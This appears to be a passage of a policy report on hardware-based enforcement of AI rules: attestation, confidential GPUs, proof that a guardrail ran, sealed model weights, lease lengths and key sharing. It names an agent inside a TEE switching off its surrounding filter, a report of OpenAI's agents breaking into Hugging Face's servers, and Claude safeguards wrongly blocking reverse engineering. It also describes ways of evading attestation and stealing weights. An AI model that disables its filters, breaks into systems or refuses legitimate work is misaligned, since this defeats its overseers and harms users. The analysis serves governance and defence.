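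The measurement has to cover a whole series of programs, because a small program in read-only memory starts a larger one, which starts the operating system, which starts the model server. Each program hashes the next before running it. The hardware combines the hashes in a register by the rule

*rᵢ = H(rᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ))*

where *cᵢ* is the *i*-th component, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Software that loads later can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice. A malicious program therefore can't erase the record of its own loading, as long as the program before it did the hashing honestly.

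The signature in step 4 is

*σ = Sign(a, m ‖ n ‖ k)*

where *a* is the attestation key, *m* the final measurement, *n* the nonce and *k* the public session key. The server sends *σ* together with *m*, *n*, *k* and a chain of certificates in which the chip's manufacturer vouches for the public counterpart of *a*. Leaving out any part allows a different kind of cheating.

| Missing part | What a dishonest provider could do |
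|---|---|
| Measurement *m* | Run any software at all on a genuine chip |
| Nonce *n* | Replay evidence from before it changed the software |
| Session key *k* | Present an honest server's evidence, then connect the regulator to another machine |
| Signature *σ* | Write whatever evidence it likes |
| Certificate chain | Sign with a key it made up itself |
| Reference values | Run unapproved software, since the regulator can't tell what the hash stands for |

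Without the session key, the provider could forward the regulator's nonce to a server running the filter, return that server's reply, and then handle the rest of the conversation on a machine without the filter. Every check in step 5 would still succeed. The session key also limits replays of old reports, because restarting the server destroys the private half of the key, and the provider then can't read anything encrypted to it. But a regulator who only wants a report, and sends nothing secret afterwards, wouldn't notice a replay without the nonce.

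A signed timestamp could replace the nonce, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs have no trustworthy internal clock. They also allow the attester to obtain a signed result from one verifier and show it to several relying parties. This saves work, but someone has to decide how long a result stays valid, since the machine's state may change just after it produces the evidence.

### Servers with many accelerators

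Large AI models run mainly on accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), so attesting only the server's main processor isn't enough. A provider could load approved software there and send the real work to an unprotected GPU. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device. One part, the lead attester, collects evidence from the others and passes it on.

In an AI server, the lead attester is typically a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system running inside a TEE on the main processor. It requests a signed report from each GPU and sets up an encrypted connection to each one. With eight GPUs, the outside verifier must check nine pieces of evidence and confirm that they belong together. Alternatively, the virtual machine can check the GPUs itself, and the verifier then needs only the processor's evidence, which includes a measurement of the code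 that does the checking.

NVIDIA's H100 was its first GPU with this protection, and support for several GPUs at once came later. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, June 2025) still listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limitation. A year later, for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models across eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor. The hardware encrypted traffic between the processor and the GPUs, and over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. They tested only one server. A model too large for one server needs the same protection on the network between machines. They describe protecting that network as structurally harder and did not measure it.

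The format of the evidence isn't settled either. As of September 2026, proposals for reporting on a processor and its GPUs together were still drafts. But there is plenty of demand for the technology. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked running key AI components in TEEs as the fourth most important measure for securing AI.

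### How much it slows a model down

Asad and Grunseid ran each model on the same server with the protection on and with it off. The protection made answering requests about 1% to 3% slower when the serving software was well configured, and 30% to 40% slower when it was used as shipped.

The difference comes mostly from the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Each takes about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for every step of generating text, which added a little over 2 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step and made it about 50% longer. The software can reduce this delay by recording the whole sequence of commands once and letting the GPU replay it. In a synthetic test, this cut the time of a protected step from 2.4 times the unprotected time to 1.04 times.

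The other main source of overhead is encrypting the traffic between GPUs, which better software can't eliminate completely. This overhead was about 1.5% for a large model on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. It was higher for short answers, at about 14% for 256 tokens (word fragments) compared with 1% for 2,048. A safety classifier that reads a long conversation and returns a one-word verdict would probably have high overhead if it ran on several GPUs, but a small classifier fits on one GPU and has no such traffic. Training was 10% to 13% slower because the GPUs exchange so much data.

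A provider that keeps 100,000 GPUs fully busy would have to buy about 3,100 more to serve the same customers after a 3% slowdown, and about 54,000 more after a 35% slowdown. A regulator could reasonably impose the smaller expense, but probably not the larger one.

Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of technology, so an independent replication would be useful. They didn't measure attestation or startup time, or test whether the protection works. Loading data onto a protected GPU was about 15 times slower than normal. This slowdown hardly matters to a provider that loads a model once and runs it for weeks, but it does matter to one that often switches models. Earlier H100 studies reviewed in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found that data transfer was an important source of overhead and that protected machines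 took longer to swap models.

### Proving that a filter ran

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system for cases where a developer may not be running the safety filter it claims to run. The developer offers an AI agent to the public and says that the agent's answers pass through a well-known filter, or guardrail. Users can't see whether they do, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent.

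The developer therefore puts the filter in an open-source wrapper program and loads the wrapper into a TEE, where the hardware measures it. The private agent goes in afterwards, and everything it receives or produces has to pass through the wrapper. For each answer, the wrapper requests an attestation that includes

*d = H(x ‖ r)*

where *x* is the user's message and *r* is the answer. The user can compute the wrapper's expected measurement from its public code, compute *d* from the conversation, and check both against the signed evidence. The agent stays secret because the measurement doesn't cover it.

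Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a TEE on Amazon's cloud. They changed a line of the filter's code in ten trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 and the answer in another 100, and the checks caught every change. Running in the TEE made the filters and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. The server cost 18.5 times as much, but that was an increase of only about 18 cents an hour, from one cent to 19, mainly because the TEE needed a machine with more memory.

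Jin and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, a content filter from Meta, caught only 54% of unsafe messages in their tests, and 41% of the messages it flagged were harmless. A valid proof would therefore assure a user that the filter had run, but not that the messages it let through were safe. A malicious developer could also study the public filter to find answers that get past it. The researchers are right to warn developers against advertising the system as proof of safety.

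To enforce an access rule, the regulator also needs to know about every server that answers customers, but attestation can't show that a provider has no other machines. One solution is for the provider to attach evidence to every answer and for the regulator to check a random sample while using the service as an ordinary customer. If a provider sent 10% of its traffic to servers without the filter, 50 random checks would miss this only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). If the provider supplied evidence only on request, it could send those requests to its compliant servers.

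### Proving which model an auditor tested

A regulator may also want to know that the model customers use is the one that passed a safety test. This is hard to show with an ordinary audit. The provider won't give the auditor its weights, and the auditor won't reveal its test questions because the provider could train the model on them.

Schnabl and colleagues let both sides send their secrets to a TEE instead. The provider and the auditor each check the TEE's attestation, then the provider encrypts the weights to the TEE's session key and the auditor does the same with the test. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed statement in a public log. The statement contains hashes of the model, the test code, the questions and the result. When a customer later uses the model in another TEE, that TEE runs the model only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with an attestation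 that links it to the audit.

Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on Amazon's cloud. It ran only on CPUs because that kind of TEE couldn't use GPUs.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| TEE on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same kind of processor, no TEE | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no TEE | $0.12 | 202 |

Schnabl and colleagues report that inference in the TEE cost 2.2 times as much as on an unprotected processor and 21.7 times as much as on a GPU. The first figure is correct, but the second is the unprotected processor's cost relative to the GPU's. At their prices, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

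Either way, most of the gap comes from running without a GPU. They expected a version on protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference, and Asad and Grunseid's measurements suggest that this estimate was too high. Audits are also occasional, so a provider can tolerate a cost per token that would be too high for daily service.

Compressing the model is a harder problem, because the compressed version performs differently. It scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the full version scored 58.9%. A TEE can attest that the compressed model was made from the full one, but a pass by the compressed model is weaker evidence about the full one. Protected GPUs with enough memory avoid this problem because the auditor can test the exact version that customers use.

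*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar record for individual decisions. When a public agency uses AI to help score a research funding application, a TEE would sign hashes of the application, the model and the scoring rules, along with the result. An appeals board could then check that the agency used the rules it had announced and didn't alter the application or the score.

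AI providers could also keep signed records of suspensions. Anthropic suspended Belo's accounts without saying which rule Belo had broken. A signed record would let an independent reviewer confirm which version of the detection system had flagged the accounts, and on what data, without publishing the system for attackers to study. It wouldn't show that the flag was justified, a distinction Bicakci also makes for grants.

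### Keeping requests private

Attestation can also protect the customer from the provider. The customer's software checks the server's evidence and then encrypts the request to the session key, so the provider's staff and the cloud company see only scrambled data. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that works this way and publishes a list of the approved versions of the model, serving software and standing instructions.

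The customer still has to know what the approved software does. If it saves a copy of every request to an unprotected disk, the attestation will be valid but the requests won't be private. Someone the customer trusts has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the published measurement.

This privacy also makes some access rules harder to enforce. The provider can still filter requests by running the filter inside the TEE and releasing only its verdict. But Anthropic's investigators found distillation campaigns by comparing requests across hundreds of accounts, and Fable 5's 30-day retention rule was meant for that kind of research. A provider that can't read requests would have to compare them inside a TEE too, using software its customers had accepted beforehand.

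A relying party can also use attestation to decide whether to release a decryption key. Birkholz and colleagues include this in their list of standard uses, giving the example of a manufacturer that sends the key for an encrypted model only to devices that pass attestation. Sealed weights, which the next section covers, depend on this use.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

Approved software can still fail to work as intended. An attacker can exploit a flaw in it after start-up without changing the measurement, which the hardware made when the software loaded. Jin and colleagues warn that a private agent able to run commands inside the TEE could switch off the filter around it. Settings can also defeat a filter. If an approved filter reads its blocking threshold from a file that the measurement leaves out, the provider can set the threshold so high that the filter never blocks anything.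 A rule that requires attestation therefore has to list what the measurement must include.

A measurement also doesn't show who owns the machine or where it is. The same software on the same model of chip produces the same hash in an Ohio hospital and in a banned company's data centre. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an employer that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The employer can identify its laptops by keeping a list of their public keys. A chip company could likewise record which customer bought each chip, but the buyer can resell it or rent it out. Checking a chip's location takes a separate method, which a later section describes.

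Such a list also sacrifices some privacy, since anyone who sees the evidence can recognise the device. Some systems avoid this by proving only that the chip belongs to a large group of genuine ones. That would not work for an access rule based on who owns the chip, because the verifier needs to know which chip it is.

Software updates cause more everyday trouble, because each one changes the hash. Suppose a server has six components, each with three acceptable versions. If one hash covers all of them, the verifier needs 3⁶ = 729 reference values. If the hardware reports a separate hash for each component, 18 are enough. Even then, someone has to add each new version promptly and remove any that turn out to have a flaw. The verifier over-blocks if it rejects honest operators who installed a security fix before it was listed, and under-blocks if it keeps accepting the flawed version. The problem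 is likely to be worse in AI, where companies change their serving software constantly. Asad and Grunseid needed patched versions to get rid of the large slowdown.

A verifier could instead accept any software that the provider has signed. Updates then cause no delay, but the provider can sign a version without the filter. If the provider had to publish the hash of every signed version in a public log, others could at least find out later. A common format for publishing reference values would also help. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists one, which was still a draft in early 2026.

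### Turning back the counter

Attestation is also weak at enforcing limits on the amount of use. Suppose a customer runs a model on its own server under a licence for 100 answers, and the approved software keeps count. The customer saves a copy of the virtual machine after 20 answers, uses the other 80, and restores the copy, which resets the counter to 20. The customer can do this repeatedly, or start several copies at once and get 80 answers from each. Attestation does not detect this because every copy runs the approved software and so produces the correct measurement.

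*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) discusses this rollback problem in a proposal for protecting AI models from extraction. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which means that Das submitted it to the IETF himself and the IETF has not endorsed it. He mainly wants to limit the release of internal data that would help someone copy a model, such as the exact probabilities behind its answers. He observes that parties usually check attestation when a session begins, not each time data leaves the machine.

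His remedy is to keep the count somewhere that restoring the software can't affect, such as a hardware counter that only goes up. The software must also deduct from the allowance before it releases anything, so that a crash or a restored copy can't undo the deduction. Das says the software doesn't need to write to permanent storage for every word, which would be slow. It could, for example, reserve ten answers at a time, so that an honest customer would lose at most ten in a crash.

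The provider could also keep the count on its own server, which is simpler and probably safer but requires the customer's machine to stay in contact. The provider of a hosted model already controls the counter, so rollback matters mainly when the model is on someone else's computer.

### Physical attacks and trust in the chip maker

All these uses depend on the attestation key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack called TEE.fail that extracted secret keys from the TEEs of both Intel and AMD, the main makers of server processors. According to The Hacker News (2025), some of the keys were attestation keys from fully updated machines that verifiers would have trusted, and the equipment for the attack cost less than $1,000. Two other attacks on TEEs had come out weeks earlier.

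The attack first broke confidentiality by exposing keys that were supposed to stay hidden. Anyone with an attestation key can also sign false evidence, so verifiers could no longer rely on the measurement either. The attack was on the main processor, but it also affected NVIDIA's protection. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker with the extracted keys could run AI workloads without any TEE protection, and the researchers showed that such workloads could still pass NVIDIA's attestation.

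The attacker needs physical access to the machine. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. Both companies treat physical attacks as outside what these products are meant to resist. That position is defensible for their main market, such as a bank that rents a server in a guarded data centre and worries about hackers and nosy administrators. It is much less reassuring when attestation is used to enforce an access rule, because the company that must comply often owns the machine. A provider that wanted to deceive its regulator, or a customer that wanted to copy encrypted weights, would have the physical access it needed.

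Attackers don't always need physical access to the machine. In February 2025, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found a flaw in AMD's processors that let malicious low-level code load despite AMD's signature check. Chip makers fix flaws like this one, but verifiers then have to stop accepting machines that lack the update, which adds to the work of maintaining the reference values.

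Someone with one stolen attestation key could in principle make any number of fake servers pass as genuine. A verifier that recognises individual chips can check whether one chip appears to be doing the work of 500, and it can reject a key once the theft is known. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for enforcing AI rules should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of trying to make it impossible. A regulator might also help by sealing server cabinets and inspecting them without warning. This seems realistic for a large company with a few known data centres, but it won't work for thousands of customers with a server each.

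The verifier also has to trust the chip maker, which could certify a false key by mistake, through a dishonest employee or under government orders. This is a serious problem for agreements between rival countries, since Chinese and American officials have little reason to trust signatures from each other's companies. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips, so that each party can rely on a chip from a maker it trusts. But every chip then receives a copy of the secret weights and test questions, so a single broken TEE can leak them.

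Cryptography could remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider could publish a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. Bicakci judges that producing such proofs still takes far too much computation for language models with tens of billions of weights.

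## Sealed weights: running a model without being able to copy it

A developer who wants customers to run a closed model without copying it has to rely on TEEs, because proofs that could replace trusted hardware still take too much computation for large models. Some customers insist on running models themselves because their data must not leave the building or because they don't want a foreign company to be able to cut them off. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that AI companies face requests to supply frontier models for infrastructure that customers control, including "sovereign clouds" inside a country's borders. If the developer handed over the weights unencrypted, only a contract would stop the customer from copying them. With sealed weights, the developer delivers an encrypted file and releases the key only to a machine that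 passes attestation and meets a stated policy.

### From encryption to expiry

The usual design has two keys. A data key *D* encrypts the weights *W*, and a master key *M* encrypts, or "wraps", the data key:

*C = Enc(D, W)* and *u = Enc(M, D)*

The customer receives *C* and *u*, while *M* stays in a key service, a guarded server that uses keys but never hands out the master key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper that Anthropic wrote with a security company, explains how a TEE gets the data key. With a lease added, the whole process works like this:

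1. The developer encrypts the weights, wraps the data key and ships both results.
2. The customer starts the approved serving software in a TEE on its own machine.
3. The software creates a temporary pair of keys, and the hardware signs an attestation that includes the public one.
4. The software sends the attestation and the wrapped data key to the key service.
5. The key service checks the attestation against its policy, which may specify the approved software, the customer and the end of the customer's licence.
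6. If everything matches, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it to the temporary public key and sends it back.
7. The software decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering requests.
8. When the lease runs out, the software stops and erases the key and the weights, unless the service has renewed the lease.

The encrypted file can be included in the software package or kept on encrypted storage, according to NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*. Because of the second key, a developer who wants to replace the master key only has to rewrap 32 bytes instead of re-encrypting the whole model, which would be 500 gigabytes for a model with 500 billion weights at one byte each.

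Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies with the same key, since a thief who stole it could open all of them. Separate keys are worth having, but they help less here than with ordinary secrets because every customer's file contains the same model and a thief only needs to open one.

Step 8 requires the software to know the time, but the customer controls the machine's clock. The software could take the time from the key service's signed messages, then measure the time elapsed since with a counter that the customer can't alter, which some processors provide. It also has to check the lease before every answer, or a customer could pause the machine and resume it after the lease had ended.

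### Who holds what

NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for this arrangement. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among several parties, of which these four matter most for access restrictions:

| Party | What it controls | What it should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, serving software, conditions for releasing the key | The customer's systems, stored data and logs |
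| Customer | Who may use the model, what data goes in, what the logs keep | Readable weights or their key |
| Platform operator | The machines, the network and the power | Readable weights, their key, or the contents of protected memory |
| Key-release authority | The list of approved software and the key service | By default, administration of the machines |

A customer that runs the model on its own premises is often the platform operator too. It can switch the model off at any time, but it shouldn't be the key-release authority, because it could then approve a program that copies the weights to a disk.

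The serving software needs just as much scrutiny, since it handles the decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to read its source code. They also recommend a build process that always turns the same source code into the same program, so that the developer and the customer can each build it and compare hashes. Otherwise, whoever builds the program could add a hidden function that exports the weights, and the hardware would still attest to the altered program.

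NVIDIA lists several threats that the architecture doesn't protect against, including flaws in the serving software, a corrupt key-release administrator, physical attacks, and side channels (clues such as timing or power use).

The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five levels of security, the top two of which are meant to withstand state-backed attackers. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, those two levels call for a trusted execution environment (TEE) that resists physical attack, audited code, and a key that the TEE generates and stores itself. Intel and AMD don't claim that their TEEs resist physical attack, so a sealed model running on one in an unfriendly customer's building would not meet the first requirement.

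The requirement about the key is also a problem when the model runs on a customer's premises. If the customer's TEE keeps the key permanently, the developer can't withhold it later and must rely on the TEE's software to enforce the lease. This matters less in the developer's own data centre, where the developer can turn the machine off.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. The developer's cloud account is the most convenient, but anyone who takes over the administrator's login can edit the policy and decrypt the weights. A machine the developer owns avoids this risk, but the developer then has to build a secure key service and check attestations correctly. If the service runs inside the TEE, the key never leaves protected memory, but some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the service might have to run continuously to avoid losing the key.

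One suggestion for especially risky models is to keep the key service offline except when a machine needs a key. This works well if each machine loads the model once and runs it for months. It doesn't work with short leases, because a service that renews hundreds of leases a day has to be online nearly all the time.

The key service also has to stop accepting old software. Suppose a developer finds a flaw in version 5 and releases version 6. A dishonest customer could start version 5, obtain the key, exploit the flaw and take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave" (an enclave is another name for a TEE). Removing version 5 from the approved list blocks new key releases, but machines already running it keep their keys until their leases expire, so a short lease speeds up repairs as well as revocations.

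### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for these arrangements. OPAQUE calls it a developer preview, and the specification has not reached version 1.0.

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes a manifest, a signed file that accompanies the model. It identifies the weights and lists the approved versions of the serving software and the evidence the hardware must supply. Both the model's builder and the custodian who runs the key service sign it. The key service must know in advance which manifest to enforce. Otherwise a customer could write a lenient manifest, sign it with its own keys, and present it as the real one.

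The format also includes leases, which require the protected software to renew its authorisation on a set schedule. If it doesn't, it must stop answering and wipe the key. Siddique cautions that developers still have to connect this rule to their serving software and to a suitable clock, and that marking a key as deleted doesn't prove it is gone from memory.

OPAQUE says it completed the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate Intel and AMD servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, but Help Net Security notes that the public demonstration runs only as an ordinary program, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. In Siddique's run, the key service released the key to software on the approved list and refused it to a modified version. A public suite of 91 tests also passes, but it uses synthetic certificates for the processor and skips the cryptographic checks on GPUs.

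These results are good evidence that the program follows its own rules, but they provide little evidence about whether a determined customer could get the weights out. OPAQUE acknowledges that a signature made with a key stolen from the hardware looks the same as a genuine one.

### How long a lease should last

Suppose a lease lasts 72 hours and the machine renews it every 24. Each renewal starts a fresh 72 hours. If the developer revokes the customer's licence just after a renewal, the customer can run the model for another 72 hours. An honest customer whose connection fails just before a renewal has 48 hours left on the lease.

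If a lease lasts *L* hours and is renewed every *R* hours, a revoked customer can keep running the model for up to *L* hours, and an honest customer can keep running it through any outage of up to *L − R* hours.

| Lease | Renewed every | Longest use after revocation | Outage always survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 45 minutes |
| 72 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | 48 hours |
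| 72 hours | 1 hour | 72 hours | 71 hours |
| 90 days | 30 days | 90 days | 60 days |

Frequent renewal helps honest customers without giving revoked ones more time, as the two 72-hour rows illustrate. But no schedule can protect honest customers for longer than it lets revoked ones continue, since *L − R* is always less than *L*. The machine can't distinguish a refusal from a broken connection. The key service could send a signed order to stop immediately, but the customer controls the network and could block it.

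A short lease amounts to a remote off-switch. With a one-hour lease, the developer could stop every customer's model within an hour by refusing to renew, and a government could order it to do so. If the key service failed for two hours, every customer's model would also stop, even though nobody had revoked anything.

Lease length would have made a large difference in the June shutdown. If customers had been running sealed copies of Fable 5 on 72-hour leases, renewed daily, and Anthropic had refused all renewals from the night of 12 June, the copies would have stopped between the nights of 14 and 15 June. With 90-day leases renewed every 30 days, they would have kept working throughout the nineteen-day shutdown. Governments that want their orders to take effect immediately will favour short leases, but customers worried about such orders will want longer ones.

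Some military and intelligence networks have no outside connection, so someone has to carry the machine's request out on a disk and bring back the signed reply. If a courier does this every 30 days and the lease has to survive *m* missed exchanges, it must last at least 30(*m* + 1) days. Allowing for one missed exchange means a 60-day lease, and a revoked customer could keep running the model for up to that long. The developer could instead place a key service inside the closed network, but then whoever runs that service decides on renewals.

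### Who should hold the key

If the developer holds the master key, it can cut off any customer by refusing to renew, and its home government can order it to. This would not have reassured the European officials who complained in June about depending on Washington. If a customer's government held the key instead, the developer could no longer cut off the customer, even for serious misuse. That government could also release the key to software that exports the weights, unless the key service accepts only software that the developer has signed.

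The key could also belong to a group. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a key among *n* members so that any *k* of them can recover it. He chose a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1,

*f(x) = s + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹*,

where *s* is the secret key, and gave member *i* the value *f(i)*. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime number. Any *k* values determine the polynomial and therefore *s*, while *k* − 1 values fit every possible key equally well. This is a mathematical proof and doesn't depend on any assumption about an attacker's computer.

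Releasing the key takes *k* of the *n* members, and blocking its release takes *n* − *k* + 1, because that leaves fewer than *k* to approve it. Each extra signature required for release therefore reduces the number of members needed to block it by one.

| Holder | Who can deny service | Who could release the key improperly |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer, or its government through it | The developer |
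| Customer's government | That government | That government |
| Any 2 of 5 members | Any 4 members | Any 2 members |
| Any 3 of 5 members | Any 3 members | Any 3 members |
| All 5 members | Any single member | All 5 together |

If the developer, the customer's government and three neutral organisations each held a share, a 3-of-5 rule would stop either side from acting alone. With daily renewals, at least three members would have to approve every customer every day, so they would probably automate their approval and only step in during a dispute. If they assembled the key on an ordinary computer, whoever ran that computer could keep a copy. Threshold decryption avoids this because each member performs part of the calculation with its own share, and the complete key never exists in one place.

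The chip makers have some power under all of these arrangements. A key service needs certificates from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA to check attestations, and all three are American companies. A European custodian could store certificates for its existing machines, but it might be unable to approve new machines if the US government told the chip makers to stop supplying certificates.

US export law has rules for encrypted technology sent separately from its key. Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.18, sending unclassified technology abroad with suitable end-to-end encryption generally isn't an export, though the exemption doesn't cover technology stored in certain countries. Section 734.19 requires the same authorisation for knowingly handing over the key as for releasing the technology. It isn't clear how these rules apply when the key enters only a TEE that the customer can't read.

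### Closed models on customers' premises

Since August 2025, Google has offered Gemini, its family of closed models, for use in customers' own data centres, including those with no outside connection. Google advertised TEE protection on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. In its launch announcement, it didn't give the length of any lease or explain how it would withdraw the model from a customer that broke its terms.

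OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but didn't mention sealed weights. OpenAI may need less protection against this customer than against most, since Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons and already has guards and vetted staff.

The Canadian company Cohere uses the same hardware for the opposite purpose. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere protects customers' requests from the cloud company and from Cohere itself. Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so auditors can check that it doesn't record or leak data. A model developer's auditor could use the same published software to check for code that saves weights. But Cohere's launch isn't evidence that a customer can't copy a model.

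Companies have shown they will install closed models in customers' buildings, but they have published little about how well the weights are protected if a customer tries to steal them.

### Machines without full protection

Many computers have no TEE large or fast enough to run a whole model. Researchers have looked for ways to restrict a model's use on such machines, with mixed results.

*Reclaiming "Open AI"* (2024) proposes a middle course between hosted models and downloadable weights, a format called OML, for "open, monetizable and loyal". Users would download the model and run it themselves, but each use would need the owner's permission. In simplified form, the converted model *M′* would take a request *x* and a permission *σ*:

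*M′(x, σ) = M(x)* if the owner signed *σ* for *x*, and a useless answer otherwise.

The user has the whole program, so they could find the check and remove it, as people do when they pirate software. A TEE could hide the check, but then the machine would need special hardware. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, could hide it on an ordinary machine, and its security rests on well-studied mathematics. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that it isn't yet practical at the scale of AI models, so enforcing permission on an ordinary machine is still only a proposal for large models.

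The first practical version of OML relies on fingerprints instead. The developer trains the model to give unusual answers to secret questions, then puts those questions to any service that may be running an unauthorised copy. If a different model would give each expected answer by chance one time in a thousand, the chance of five independent matches is one in 10¹⁵. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery et al., 2025) added 24,576 fingerprints to a small Llama model without making it noticeably worse. Fingerprints can identify a copy behind a public service, but they can't stop anyone from using it or find a copy that someone runs in private.

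Another approach protects only part of the model. The TEE does the sensitive steps and sends the heavy multiplications to an ordinary GPU, with the weights disguised. A simple disguise is to shuffle the columns of a weight matrix *W* with a secret permutation *P*. The TEE shuffles the input *x* to match, and the GPU still gets the right result because

*(WP)(P⁻¹x) = Wx*.

*DistilLock* (Mohanty et al., 2025) uses disguised weights to let a customer train a small model from a proprietary one without sending data to the provider or seeing the proprietary model's weights. Mohanty and colleagues report that the system stopped unauthorised copying in their tests and remained efficient.

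Other researchers have broken similar schemes. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) attacked systems that keep only some layers of a model in a TEE, and used public models to recover much of what those systems were supposed to protect. In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues undid the disguise on language models by matching the disguised weights to those of the public model from which the private one had been fine-tuned. The attack needs a closely related public model, so it threatens a bank's customised version of Llama more than a frontier model trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues also proposed a stronger disguise that resisted their own attack, but nobody has proved that it will resist others.

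A licence can also be tied to a particular chip. In *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (2020), Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava trained a network together with a secret key stored in the chip. For each artificial neuron, one bit of the key decides whether the chip flips the sign of the result before passing it on. Anyone can download the weights, but without the right key the signs are wrong and the network gives wrong answers. The researchers tested this on image classifiers far smaller than a modern language model. The method doesn't provide revocation by itself, because a chip that holds the key permanently keeps working after the customer's licence ends or the customer sells the chip.

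### Leaks, imitation and published weights

If one customer extracts the weights, revoking that customer's lease won't disable the copy, because it doesn't need a key. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of sites. If each site independently has a probability *p* of leaking the model in a year, the chance of at least one leak among *n* sites is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.1%, this is about 2% for 20 sites and 63% for 1,000. Leaks are unlikely to be independent, since one flaw in a popular chip could expose every site that uses it. A developer worried about theft might therefore supply sealed copies to a few governments but not to a thousand companies.

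A customer can also keep the encrypted file after its licence ends and wait for a way to open it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "harvest now, decrypt later" and mention future quantum computers as one possibility. The weak point may be the message in step 6, which delivers the data key. Large quantum computers would threaten the common public-key methods used for that message much more than the cipher that protects the weights, so someone who recorded it could recover the key years later. Quantum-resistant public-key methods reduce this risk. A long delay also limits the commercial harm, since a five-year-old model may be worth little, but instructions for making a virus don't go out of date in the same way.

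The customer can also train another model on the sealed model's answers without seeing its weights. A sealed server that produces 2,000 tokens a second could generate 13 million answers of 500 tokens each in under six weeks. That is about as many exchanges as Anthropic counted in MiniMax's distillation campaign, but with a sealed server Anthropic would have no traffic to inspect. The approved software could limit the number of answers or look for suspicious patterns, provided the customer couldn't reset its counter.

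A model's answers can even reveal part of its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer from each of two older OpenAI models for under $20 by analysing the probabilities the service returned. One layer is only a small part of a model, but the attack is a good reason for sealed software to return text without exact probabilities.

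Developers can't seal weights they have already published. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signatures for such weights, so that companies can check they have the original file. Signatures protect users from tampered copies, but they don't restrict what dishonest users do with the weights. A developer can still seal its next model, and a company can seal its own improvements to an open one, but the published version remains available to everybody.

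Some people consider that an advantage. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to ban open weights, partly because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. A sealed copy of Claude on Hugging Face's own machines would not have helped if the approved software included the same filters, because Hugging Face couldn't have removed them without losing the key.

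## Controls on the user's device and on the chip

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the remaining places to enforce a rule are the user's device and the chip. Controls there can also support rules about hosted models, because they give the provider information that a request doesn't contain. But the restricted person or company often owns the equipment, and so can take it apart.

### Checking the phone and the app

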